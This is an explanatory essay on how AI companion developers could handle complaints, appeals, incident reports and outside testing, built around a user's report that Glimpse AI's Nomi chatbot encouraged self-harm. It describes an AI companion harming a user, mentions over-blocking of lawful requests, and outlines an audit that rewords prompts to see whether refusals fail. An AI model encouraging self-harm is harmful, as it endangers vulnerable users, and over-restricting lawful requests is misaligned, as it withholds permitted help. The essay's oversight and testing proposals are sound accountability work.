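A company with good rules can still overlook a complaint in its support queue. The United Nations recommends that businesses run a complaints procedure with an indicative time frame for each stage. For a report of danger to life, a company might reply within a day, take an interim step within a week and give a final decision within a month. The interim step could be as simple as adding a crisis message or switching off unprompted messages while engineers investigate.

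One named person should make the decision and sign the reasons for it. At a company as small as Glimpse AI, that could be the chief executive. A signed decision would have let Nowatzki know whether anyone with the authority to change Nomi had read his ticket.

People should be able to appeal a developer's refusal to fix a dangerous output they reported, or a new filter that takes something away from them. The OSCE declaration recommends a prompt and specific time limit for appeals against content decisions, with human oversight when the context is difficult or the measure is severe. A small company could send appeals to an outside expert whom both it and the person appealing accept, which the Guiding Principles allow. It should also not penalize people for complaining, since losing access to a user forum, as Nowatzki did, would discourage others from reporting problems.

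Incident reports let outsiders check how the procedure works. A company could publish the number of complaints it received, how long each decision took, and what it changed or declined to change. It should leave out suicide methods and anything that identifies the person who complained. The reports should also cover lawful requests that the company blocked by mistake. The Council of Europe notes that several projects already track AI incidents, but a considerable gap remains in monitoring undue restrictions on expression.

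Outsiders still need to test what a company reports, and no one did this for Glimpse AI's answers to Australia's regulator. A tester should first repeat the request that led to the complaint, then reword it, because refusals in Mittal's audit fell sharply after rewording. The tester should also send harmless requests on the same subject to see which ones the fix blocks. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) takes a related approach to political journalism, treating distorted facts as a threat to access to information and slanted answers as a threat to freedom of thought.

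To test Nomi, someone could start a new character on default settings, as Nowatzki did, and tell it about a plan to die. They would then ask a second new character for help with a eulogy for a friend who had killed himself, and check what both characters sent overnight.
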